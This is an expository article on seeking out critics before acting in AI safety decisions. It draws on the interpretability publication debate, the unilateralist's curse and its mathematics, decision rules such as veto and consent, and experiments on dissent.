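# Seeking Out Critics Before Acting in AI Safety Decisions

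## What it means to ask critics first

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence through technical research, company rules and public policy. People who work in it can cause the harm they want to prevent. For example, a researcher might publish a finding that speeds up dangerous development, or a campaigner might win a law that backfires. Asking critics first is a precaution against such mistakes. Before they act, the people behind a plan ask others who already doubt it what is wrong with it.

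### A result that could help either side

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. Safety researchers hope it will let them catch a system that deceives its users, but it could also help a company build a stronger system. A safety group with a new finding therefore has to choose between publishing it, showing it to a few trusted colleagues and keeping it private.

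The worry had a particular trigger. H3 was a new design for language models, and some safety researchers on Twitter feared that interpretability work had led to it. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, that alarm was one reason why two researchers wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. (The same commenter thought that H3 itself should change few minds either way.)

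The two researchers found no general answer. They proposed judging each piece of work by how far it advances alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how far it advances capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. Work with high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and the rest would be shared widely. They conceded that work that does more for alignment probably also does more for capabilities, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that interpretability was still too weak to matter. Because opinions differed so much, they asked five people in the field for theirs and printed the replies.

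Richard, who gave only his first name, thought publishing almost all such work was straightforwardly good. Neel Nanda wanted a large and thriving field and thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish; he feared that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse people. Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Lucius expected the depth of understanding that alignment requires to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, and he wanted researchers to establish norms of secrecy early. Nate Soares went furthest, saying that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community whose members share research freely with each other, keep it from outsiders and promise not to use it for capabilities.

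Richard would give a group about to publish no reason to hesitate, but Soares would tell it that the plan rests on a mistake.

That exchange is some years old, but newer work has not resolved the question. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, says that the balance between attack and defence in that area is unsettled and that no public benchmark yet measures it.

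### Why the sign is uncertain

An action's sign is positive if its overall effect is better than what would have happened otherwise, and negative if it is worse. This comparison makes the sign easy to misjudge. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on socially useful careers, gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The student's first aid looks helpful, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the patient gets worse care.

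The effect of a publication depends largely on who can use it and how soon they would have managed without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, described a dispute between researchers who want more restraint in disclosing code and results and others who want the field to be actively open. According to the summary in *Autonomous Research Agents*, they argue that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of the field, and that AI researchers should not simply copy programmers' customs for disclosing software flaws.

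*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this dependence mathematically for open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download the trained numbers that make up an AI model. If the developer withholds them, everyone has to wait for a substitute, but some wait longer than others. In the simplest version, the waiting times are exponential, with rate λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders, so the chance that a party still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If, to use invented figures, adversaries wait six months on average and defenders eighteen, then after a year about 14% of the adversaries would still lack the capability, against about 51% of the defenders. Whenever λ_S exceeds λ_D, immediate release adds more to the defenders' expected capability than to that of the sophisticated adversaries, provided both find the model equally useful. This result concerns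 access and does not settle who ends up better off, because opportunists who would never have found a substitute may misuse the release, and some losses are permanent. A critic who knows one of these quantities better than the developer does, such as how soon a hostile state would have its own version, could reverse the decision.

Brinkman, in *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, on the "huge uncertainty about the sign" of ambitious work in AI. Karnofsky put the odds that such work helps at "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even, and he nevertheless called AI safety a great cause. Those odds leave open how much good or harm would follow, so an action with nearly even odds might still be well worth taking if its possible benefits are much larger than its possible harms. *Quotes*, a collection of recent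 remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, raises a more radical doubt. Its compiler is sceptical that anyone can weigh the benefits and the backfire effects precisely enough to call such work positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgement. If that is right, no number of critics could establish that a plan is good on balance, but they could still point out a particular harm that the group has overlooked and can avoid.

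Nanda responded to this kind of worry by narrowing the question. He thought long chains of indirect effects were too hard to track, but that it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of the system.

The same uncertainty hangs over quite different decisions:

- Publishing can be delicate even when the subject is safety testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to merely testing for them, could be sensitive to share.
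- Releasing a model raises the question on a larger scale. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University about an article in TIME, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos among the models to which companies have restricted access, out of concern about cybersecurity and biological research.
- A funder can pay for a harmful project, or draw good staff into a mediocre one.
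- Lobbying is risky on Karnofsky's view because most things that touch policy have a high chance of being negative. In a remark that *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* reproduces, he extends this to alignment research, since its results shape what policymakers do.
- Founding an organisation can discourage others from entering the same area. 80,000 Hours believes that it did this itself when it announced its research into careers.
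- A company that changes its safety policy, for instance its rules on when to halt a dangerous project, may alter what its rivals feel free to do.

### Consultation, consent and veto

Consultation means asking for views before a decision while keeping the right to decide, so a group can go ahead even if a critic persuades half the people in the room. Under a consent rule, the group may act only once certain people have agreed, so the plan cannot proceed if they stay silent. A veto lets one party stop an action alone, but the plan proceeds if no one objects. A committee that gives consent by majority vote can overrule its most worried member, but if ten people each hold a veto, whether the plan goes ahead depends on the most pessimistic of them.

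Advice to consult critics can become a rule that gives them a collective veto. 80,000 Hours tells people to run a project past informed colleagues and to drop it if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm. Elsewhere, the same article sets a higher threshold, telling people to hold back when most of the field would disagree. Many contested projects would fall between these two thresholds. The reason for any such rule is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors who can each take a step alone to take it more often than is best. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

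*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of research practice that requires formal consent for secrecy. Researchers who want to withhold part of a safety result must convene a committee of at least the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study and an external expert. The committee signs a form that covers who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies and when the decision will be reviewed. If any part of the form is blank, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. Anyone who finds the restriction excessive can challenge it before a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision.

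Navaie makes openness the default, while a critic such as Soares would presumably put the burden of proof on those who publish. The choice of default matters a lot when nobody can show whether publishing does more good than harm. The committee also has a weakness, since the person who wants the restriction sits on it.

### Who counts as a critic

A critic is someone who doubted the planned action, or the beliefs behind it, before being asked. This excludes several people a careful organisation might consult.

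A friendly adviser believes in the plan and wants it to go well. They will catch a weak argument or an unrealistic budget, but may never ask whether the project should exist. Success makes this worse. 80,000 Hours observes that as people succeed, others become less inclined to doubt them and more worried about criticising them, and it urges project leaders to seek advisers who will stand up to them.

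A hired tester attacks a system or a claim, usually within limits set by the client. In AI, a "red team" does this by trying to make a model misbehave. A tester may find every hole in a model's safeguards and have no opinion on whether the company should release the model. A devil's advocate, a colleague whose manager has told them to argue the other side, does address the decision, but on assignment rather than from conviction. Navaie includes both red teams and devil's advocates in the proposed code. Both can be valuable, and a tester may also be a critic, but using either does not ensure that the company hears from someone who thinks the plan is wrong.

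Who counts as a critic depends on the plan. Soares is a critic of publishing interpretability results, while Richard and Nanda are critics of keeping them secret. A cautious organisation can easily forget that holding back has critics too, because holding back doesn't feel like a plan.

Outside scrutiny of any kind seems uncommon in the field. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found no evidence that outsiders had repeated, audited or attacked the main result of any of them. The evidence is weak because it comes from ten papers and a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such scrutiny extends to 27.8%. The pilot also looked at whether outsiders had checked finished claims, not whether anyone had asked them about a plan beforehand.

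### From choosing critics to answering them

Asking critics involves five steps: choosing them, hearing them, weighing what they say, deciding, and answering them. The group has to begin while it can still change its mind, because an objection is much harder to accept once the group has hired staff or promised a release date.

The group chooses critics by stating what it intends to do and looking for people who doubt the plan. In the interpretability case, this means finding someone like Soares as well as someone like Nanda, and perhaps a researcher outside the safety community who knows how engineers would use the result.

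Consulting critics is awkward when the plan concerns dangerous information, because a critic cannot judge a finding without seeing it. Lucius complained that researchers in different organisations had hardly any secure and trusted channels for talking to one another, and suggested confidentiality agreements, resting on honour alone if necessary. Navaie proposes a range of disclosure options, from full publication through redacted publication and controlled access for vetted outsiders to delayed release. Controlled access would let a critic examine a result before the public can.

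The group then weighs each objection by how likely it is to be true and how bad the outcome would be if it is. Counting the critics on each side is not enough. The LessWrong post says that opinions in the field seemed hard to combine, and the five replies support this. Richard and Soares disagree about how much danger there is, while Casper questions whether interpretability is the right category to worry about.

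The decision can fall between going ahead and giving up. A group might circulate its result privately for some months, or publish the finding without the code.

Finally, the group tells its critics what it decided, which objections changed the plan and why the others did not. A group that skips this step can cite its consultation to look respectable even if it ignored everything it heard, a practice known as legitimation. In Navaie's scheme, the response is a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed.

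### Two opposite failures

A group can act without hearing an objection that it would have heard if it had asked. 80,000 Hours describes a newcomer who learns that some technology could be used as a catastrophic weapon and decides to raise public awareness so that politicians will feel pressure to respond. The campaign may instead alert people who want such a weapon. Someone with more experience could have pointed this out in a short conversation, but newcomers often can't tell which information is sensitive, so they don't know to ask.

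The opposite failure is to drop a good action because someone objected. The same article tells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply. But after miscommunications and quarrels within the hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank, and the hospital demoted him. The practice lapsed, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. 80,000 Hours draws a lesson about clear communication from this, but it is equally a reason not to treat the objections of respected colleagues as decisive. A comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that where most people take their opinion from one guru, anything the guru dislikes looks like a reckless solo act, even if everyone who thinks independently supports it.

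*EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) describes failure by omission as much less salient than failure by commission. It was written about donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A good project that nobody started is harder to notice than a harmful one with victims and a name attached to it. Advice to consult critics can add to this imbalance if people take it as advice to do nothing. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer noted that discussions of the subject easily collapse into "Doing projects is good" or "Doing projects is bad", though they think the answer lies somewhere in the middle. 80,000 Hours expects people who are already cautious to take its warnings most to heart, and Nanda saw newcomers agonise over the dangers of first projects that were unlikely to produce good research,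 let alone a real capabilities advance.

80,000 Hours distinguishes between thinking a project is useless and expecting it to do harm. If a colleague calls a project useless, that is little reason to abandon it, especially if they have thought about it only for a moment, since every project leaves somebody unexcited. But if a colleague expects the project to do harm, the group needs to examine that claim before going ahead.

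## Why private judgement misleads well-meaning actors

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants ruined large tracts of farmland. Plenty of other people could have introduced rabbits before him. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, which can occur without stupidity or bad motives. When many people can each take a step alone, the person who takes it is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, and the most favourable of many estimates is likely to be too favourable.

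This effect closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders are right on average about what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders. The average of many independent judgements becomes more accurate as a group gets larger, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem. But when anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides, and that estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows.

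### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose that N actors could each undertake some initiative, and that its true value to the common good is V no matter who undertakes it. Each actor estimates V with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other actors' errors. Each acts if their estimate is positive and otherwise refrains.

Let F be the chance that one actor refrains. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N refrain is F^N, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − F^N. Unless F is 1, meaning that no one could ever make a big enough mistake to act, F^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so with enough actors somebody is almost certain to go ahead.

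Suppose an initiative has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time, so F, the probability that an actor holds back, is about 0.84. Even if every actor is equally careful, the chance that at least one acts rises to 29% with two actors, almost exactly 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

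If the true value were +1 instead, at least one of the five actors would act more than 99.9% of the time, which is what everyone would want. Letting each actor decide alone therefore almost never makes the group miss a good initiative, but it leaves the group less protected against bad ones, particularly the mildly bad ones that a sensible person could easily mistake for good.

The model fits the publication of a dangerous finding fairly well, since one person's disclosure makes everyone else's silence pointless. Each person who could replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, was in this position. The model fits less well where others can undo the action, although Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder form of the problem remains. People waste resources on reversing mistakes, they may notice the damage too late, and those who disagree may waste effort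 repeatedly undoing each other's actions.

Joseph Rotblat's story shows how an error in the estimate can look to the person making it. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues and so set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but he had judged both the German threat and the chance of offensive use largely alone.

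### Why like-minded advisers help much less

Suppose the five actors instead share their estimates and act only if the average is positive. Averaging is the simplest pooling rule (a formula that combines several people's estimates into one). Independent errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The group acts by mistake only if the average is too high by more than 1, or 2.24 standard deviations, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Pooling therefore cuts the risk from 58% to 1.3%, even though each person's own estimate is no more accurate.

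That result depends heavily on the independence of the errors. People who rely on the same evidence, training or circle make correlated errors. If every pair of actors has errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With five actors and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68 instead of 0.2, and the chance that the average is positive is about 11%. Their average varies as much as that of about one and a half independent judges. Adding more actors of the same kind barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below the correlation, ρ. Even a thousand of them would approve the harmful initiative nearly 10% of the time.

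Averaging people's judgements removes their individual errors but not the errors they share. Five interpretability researchers might all assume that engineers at AI companies would need two years to use a finding. If one has misread an experiment and another is feeling unusually optimistic, a conversation will correct those errors. But if the real figure is six months, talking to each other can make them all more confident in the same mistake.

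If an actor averages their estimate with that of one outsider who is equally accurate but whose errors are independent, the risk falls to about 8%, which is lower than any number of advisers whose errors are correlated at 0.6 could achieve. However, this calculation assumes the outsider is chosen at random, whereas a group picks a critic because they already doubt the plan. The critic's verdict is therefore predictable and adds little information, though their reasons may add a great deal. A group that simply averaged in the scores of its known opponents would reject good plans.

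Correlated errors also weaken the curse. When five actors decide separately and their errors correlate at 0.6, at least one acts 38% of the time, compared with 58% when errors are independent, because their estimates spread less widely and the highest is less extreme. A close-knit field may therefore produce fewer reckless individuals than a scattered one. But its members also gain less from pooling their judgements, which reduces the risk by a factor of three to four, compared with about forty-five for independent errors.

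### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the unilateralist's curse. It applies to people acting for the common good when any one of several could undertake or spoil an initiative alone. Each should reduce their likelihood of doing so to a level that, if everyone did the same, would be expected in advance to lift the curse. They don't have to adopt the majority's beliefs. The paper describes three ways to comply: collective deliberation, meta-rationality and moral deference.

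Collective deliberation means sharing data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope of resolving disagreement. It is the obvious place to start, and asking critics is one form of it. But the people who could act may not know of each other, communication takes time, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to disclose the information at all. People also often still disagree after seeing all the evidence and talking it through.

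A meta-rational actor treats disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Real people start from different priors, so the theorem is of limited use. Auctions offer a more practical approach. A shrewd bidder asks what the item would be worth *given that* her bid turned out to be the highest, and bids that lower amount. Similarly, someone considering acting unilaterally can ask what the initiative is worth if everyone else who could have undertaken it has decided against it.

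Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when true values are themselves normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. Because true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do, an actor whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of half that, 0.27. Their decision matters only if the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, and learning this lowers the expected value to zero, which makes acting no better than refraining.

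If four actors adopt the higher threshold, an initiative with a true value of −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while one with a true value of +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time. But to set it, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are, how often such initiatives turn out well and what rule the others follow. The paper expresses doubt that people can usually manage this.

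Moral deference requires less calculation. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sums it up as "comply in action, defy in thought": actors keep their own opinion of the initiative but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide while everyone else abstains, would reduce the chance of a harmful action to that of a single actor's error, which is 16% in the example. Bostrom and his colleagues admit that this rule is unlikely to be adopted and offers no protection if the tallest person is biased.

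"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes norms for actors who could each go ahead alone. One is to defer to institutions that already prevent solo action. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material open to misuse and to take outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped. Deference works less well across borders, since the country that views an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Another norm is to promote a majority vote among those able to act and abide by it. Actors who cannot communicate can each imagine how the vote would go and act only if they think a majority would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so the imagined vote will be too favourable, but it should still restrain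 those who know they are unusually optimistic.

### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everybody's cooperation, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr remained in the underworld. A real example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic estimate of what the resolution would do.

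The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If an action has a true value of +1 and each of five people can stop it, at least one will wrongly object 58% of the time. With ten people, the figure is 82%. The table shows the chance that the action goes ahead under each of five decision rules, with five actors.

| Decision rule | Value −1, independent errors | Value −1, errors correlated at 0.6 | Value +1, independent errors |
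|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 12% | 97% |
| Act if the average estimate is positive | 1.3% | 11% | 98.7% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 2% | 42% |

A veto gives the best protection against the harmful action, but it also blocks more than half of the good ones. If an organisation promises to drop its plan whenever any critic objects, one mistaken critic can stop a good plan, and each added critic makes this more likely. A critic who holds a veto should therefore apply the same correction as a would-be unilateralist, but in the opposite direction, by asking how good the plan probably is if everyone else who has looked at it approves.

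In the table, at a correlation of 0.6, the majority approves the harmful action about four times as often as it would if the voters' errors were independent. A technical note in the 2013 paper, that a certain level of correlation between voters does not impair majority voting, may therefore hold only for weak correlations.

### What rational actors would do

The 58% figure applies to people who act on their own estimate without considering the others. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses mathematics from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on jury voting to analyze the case where people do consider the others but still cannot talk to them.

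Suppose three researchers could each publish a risky paper. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each researcher has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. Each plans to publish if their impression is favourable. A researcher's decision to publish then matters only if the other two stay silent, which would mean that both had unfavourable impressions. Given two unfavourable impressions and one favourable one, the chance that publication is good is only 25%. So a researcher who expects the others to follow this policy should stay silent, even with a favourable impression.

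But permanent silence doesn't work either. If nobody would publish whatever their impression, the researcher can learn nothing from the other two's silence and might as well trust their own impression and publish. The stable solution is to randomise, with people who have an unfavourable impression staying silent and people who have a favourable one publishing with a fixed probability. That probability is about 15% for fifteen researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time and who regard a harmful publication and a missed good one as equally bad.

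Under the formulas, fifteen naive researchers would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time, and fifteen rational ones about 43% of the time. The rational ones would also leave a good paper unpublished about 18% of the time. If the fifteen met and took a majority vote, they would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. Foresight therefore keeps harmful publication from being nearly certain, as the essay contends, but conferring works much better. The better argument for consulting people is that even perfectly rational actors do badly when they have to guess what others know.

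### What people do in experiments

Evidence is mixed on whether real people reason this way. The essay mentions laboratory juries in which individuals did respond to such considerations and federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality, but the evidence on unilateral decisions is less encouraging.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments gave written scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Others had laypeople play economic games. In these situations, everyone who could impose an event shared the same goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

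Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, sets out the rules of one of these games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a signal pointing to one of the boxes and a number from 51 to 100 giving the percentage chance that the signal is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses to impose box B, which binds everyone.

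Under these rules, the curse can make a group of five do worse than one of its members would alone, even though the group has five times as much information. A person playing alone who follows every signal finds the prize about 75% of the time. Five people who each impose box B whenever their own signal points to it find the prize only about 62% of the time. If each of them imposed box B only on a signal of roughly 82 or more, they would find the prize about 86% of the time.

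Across their studies, Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which sometimes stops them from imposing an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose too often, but fear of sole responsibility reduces the excess when only a few people can impose and they know the stakes are high.

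This is useful evidence, particularly because some of the participants were AI researchers. But it is a limited guide to what such people would do at work, since answering a written scenario has no real consequences, and the prize in Baldava's version of the game is a cent or a dollar. If the pattern carries over, the curse should be weaker among the heads of a few leading companies than among the many researchers who can post a result online. Caviola, who co-wrote the study, also lists it under a title that attributes unilateral decisions to failures of reasoning. If that is right, explaining the problem might help.

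The fear of sole responsibility is an unreliable safeguard, however. It depends on how much blame a person expects, not on what other people know, so it will also hold back someone who has good reason to act. It may even make superficial consultation dangerous. Someone who runs a plan past five close colleagues can feel that the responsibility is now shared, but if the colleagues think alike, the plan is hardly any safer. This danger is a conjecture, though it follows naturally from the experiments and the arithmetic of correlated errors.

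Lewis and colleagues give the example of a team that unilaterally decided to synthesise the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and publish it, when other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis had already asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and considered what could follow if one scientist in a hundred pursued research that ought to be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1% chance of misjudging such a project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would go ahead.

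### Whether history supports the mavericks

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* accepts that the effect exists but denies that it justifies a general principle of conformity. The essay lists people whose solo actions did a great deal of good, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false. It adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, loss of funding and promotion, and, at the extreme, punishment. On this view, those who want someone to hold back should argue from the specific harm they expect, not from a general suspicion of acting alone.

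Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. In the 2013 text they wrote that it is not at all clear from history that universal adoption of the principle would have made things better. The principle could be read as telling Galileo to obey the Church, which they called an embarrassing implication. They offered several explanations for this historical record. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. Humanity may in effect have made one large bet on science and innovation and been lucky that it succeeded. Or past scholars may have deferred so heavily to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

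What people should do depends on which explanation is right. If the mavericks were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting an excess of deference that still exists, removing only the curse would make things worse. The authors suspected that deference in science had weakened since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first. That seems plausible for published discoveries, but less obviously true of a junior employee who doubts their employer's plans. The pressure to conform probably varies a good deal from one decision to the next.

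Several of the essay's heroes are also weak evidence against the model. The model concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, whereas Schindler and Tubman opposed people whose goals were monstrous. A commenter under the essay makes the same point about Galileo and the leak of the Pentagon Papers, and thinks the curse fits effective altruists better because they do share a conception of the common good. But the communities that best fit the model's assumption of shared goals are often those whose members read the same things and learn from the same people, so their errors are also the most strongly correlated. They will therefore learn least by checking with each other, although they have good reason to check with others before acting.

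Semmelweis is a harder case for the principle, because most of his colleagues were wrong even though they presumably wanted their patients to live. Majority opinion is good evidence only to the extent that people reached it separately, and doctors with the same training had not. Another commenter's advice to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" would help here. It means that people should develop their own views without deferring to anyone, and then draw on many such views before taking an important step. This is close to the slogan in the 2013 paper. Conformity of opinion would be self-defeating, because a group whose members all adopt the group's view no longer has independent estimates to pool.

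### Where the curse still bites

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but asks where it matters. He thinks society has often already dealt with the problem without needing anyone to be especially rational. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later testing exists to catch those effects. An entrepreneur whose idea most people consider worthless will probably fail, but an economy benefits when such people try. Courts, markets and politics use individual bias and error instead of requiring everyone to correct for them.

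According to Armstrong, extra caution is needed where no such protection exists, and he names three areas:

- Tail risks, meaning very unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes, are so rare that institutions have had little chance to learn from them. With few data, people depend on models that give very different answers, so estimates spread widely and the highest is further from the truth.
- Under-regulated areas leave nobody to catch a mistake. When a manufacturer put lead into petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective means of controlling pollution.
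- New technologies usually arrive before the rules that govern them. A large technology company can deliver a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, so Armstrong expects more care from such a company than from a small one.

He wrote in 2016 that future AI, but not the AI of that time, belonged in all three. This is a reasonable answer to the historical objection, because most of the celebrated mavericks worked on things that others could correct if they went wrong.

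Armstrong's account of tail risks includes an example of consultation that failed to supply independent judgement. Some virologists had altered influenza viruses in ways that could cause a disaster if the viruses escaped or someone copied the methods. When challenged, they pointed to internal reviews and to reviews by researchers with closely aligned priorities. In terms of the model, they had asked several people but obtained little more than one opinion. Such reviews are standard for ordinary research, but Armstrong sees no reason to suppose they suit large tail risks.

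The reasoning so far depends on knowing whose judgements count, which Bostrom and colleagues admit in the 2013 text is often unclear. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, could have imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. Most of those people held high security clearances and would presumably have voted against the leak, so he would have kept quiet. A vote that included the American public might have gone the other way. Conformity within a powerful group can also serve that group at everyone else's expense, as it would if a cartel of mafia bosses learned to trust one another's judgement and stopped falling out.

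Even an honest vote among those able to act can be skewed in favor of acting, since people who decided long ago that an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to undertake it. For example, a poll of the companies capable of building some dangerous AI system would leave out everyone who declined to found such a company, and a poll of their staff would leave out everyone who refused to apply.

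## Which critics are asked and which are left out

Any list of critics leaves people out, as does a poll of those able to act. Whoever draws up the list decides much of the criticism the group will hear.

### What makes a critic useful

A useful critic makes different mistakes from the group, knows the subject, can speak freely and is willing to engage with the plan. Few people have all four qualities, partly because having one makes it harder to have another.

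Critics who know a subject well tend to be less independent, because people usually learn it from the same teachers, papers and colleagues as everyone else in the field. A less knowledgeable critic can help just as much if their errors are independent and their estimate gets less weight. In the earlier example of a harmful initiative, an actor deciding alone wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. If the actor averages their estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with theirs at 0.6, the risk falls to 13%. An outsider whose errors are independent but twice as large reduces the risk by the same amount if the actor gives the outsider's estimate a weight of one fifth. If the actor weights both estimates equally, the risk is higher than if they had asked nobody, at 19%.

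A poorly informed outsider can be as valuable a critic as a well-informed colleague, but only to someone who can tell how poorly informed the outsider is, which is often hard. Reasons are easier to check than estimates, and an outsider who is wrong about most of a plan may still know the one fact that shows it would fail.

Access also makes people less free to speak. Those who know an unreleased model best usually work for its developer or have signed an agreement with the developer, and an academic may hope for a grant or early access to the next model. Critics who risk nothing by speaking often lack access to the model.

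The most committed opponents may refuse to take part. Someone who wants AI development to stop has little reason to spend weeks improving a company's release plan, and may fear that helping will look like approval. Someone who considers AI catastrophe a fantasy may find the whole discussion a waste of time. Those who accept an invitation are therefore likely to be milder critics than those who decline. A group can still read what the others have published, but it can't ask them follow-up questions. One sceptic also can't represent all the others, since one may doubt that machines will become very capable while another expects capable machines to remain easy to control.

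### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Assigning a colleague to play devil's advocate seems to avoid these difficulties, since the colleague already knows the subject, has access and can't decline. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an assigned critic is as effective as one who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a legal case about how much compensation to award. She believed she was deliberating with three other people, but the researchers had scripted everything they wrote. On the first ballot, two of them agreed with her that compensation should be low. In one condition the third, person B, agreed as well. In the others, B argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical either way,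 so only the participant's belief about B's sincerity differed. Afterwards she listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated her own from those that paraphrased the case materials or other people's comments.

In comparisons with a sincere dissenter, the devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether this was because nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was hidden, one known to agree with the position they had to argue, and one known to disagree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the devil's advocate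 who believed the assigned argument. Being told to object seems to weaken an objection even when the speaker believes it.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree, whereas someone who truly disagrees gets them to think. She adds that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. If she's right, a group shouldn't choose only critics it expects to be right.

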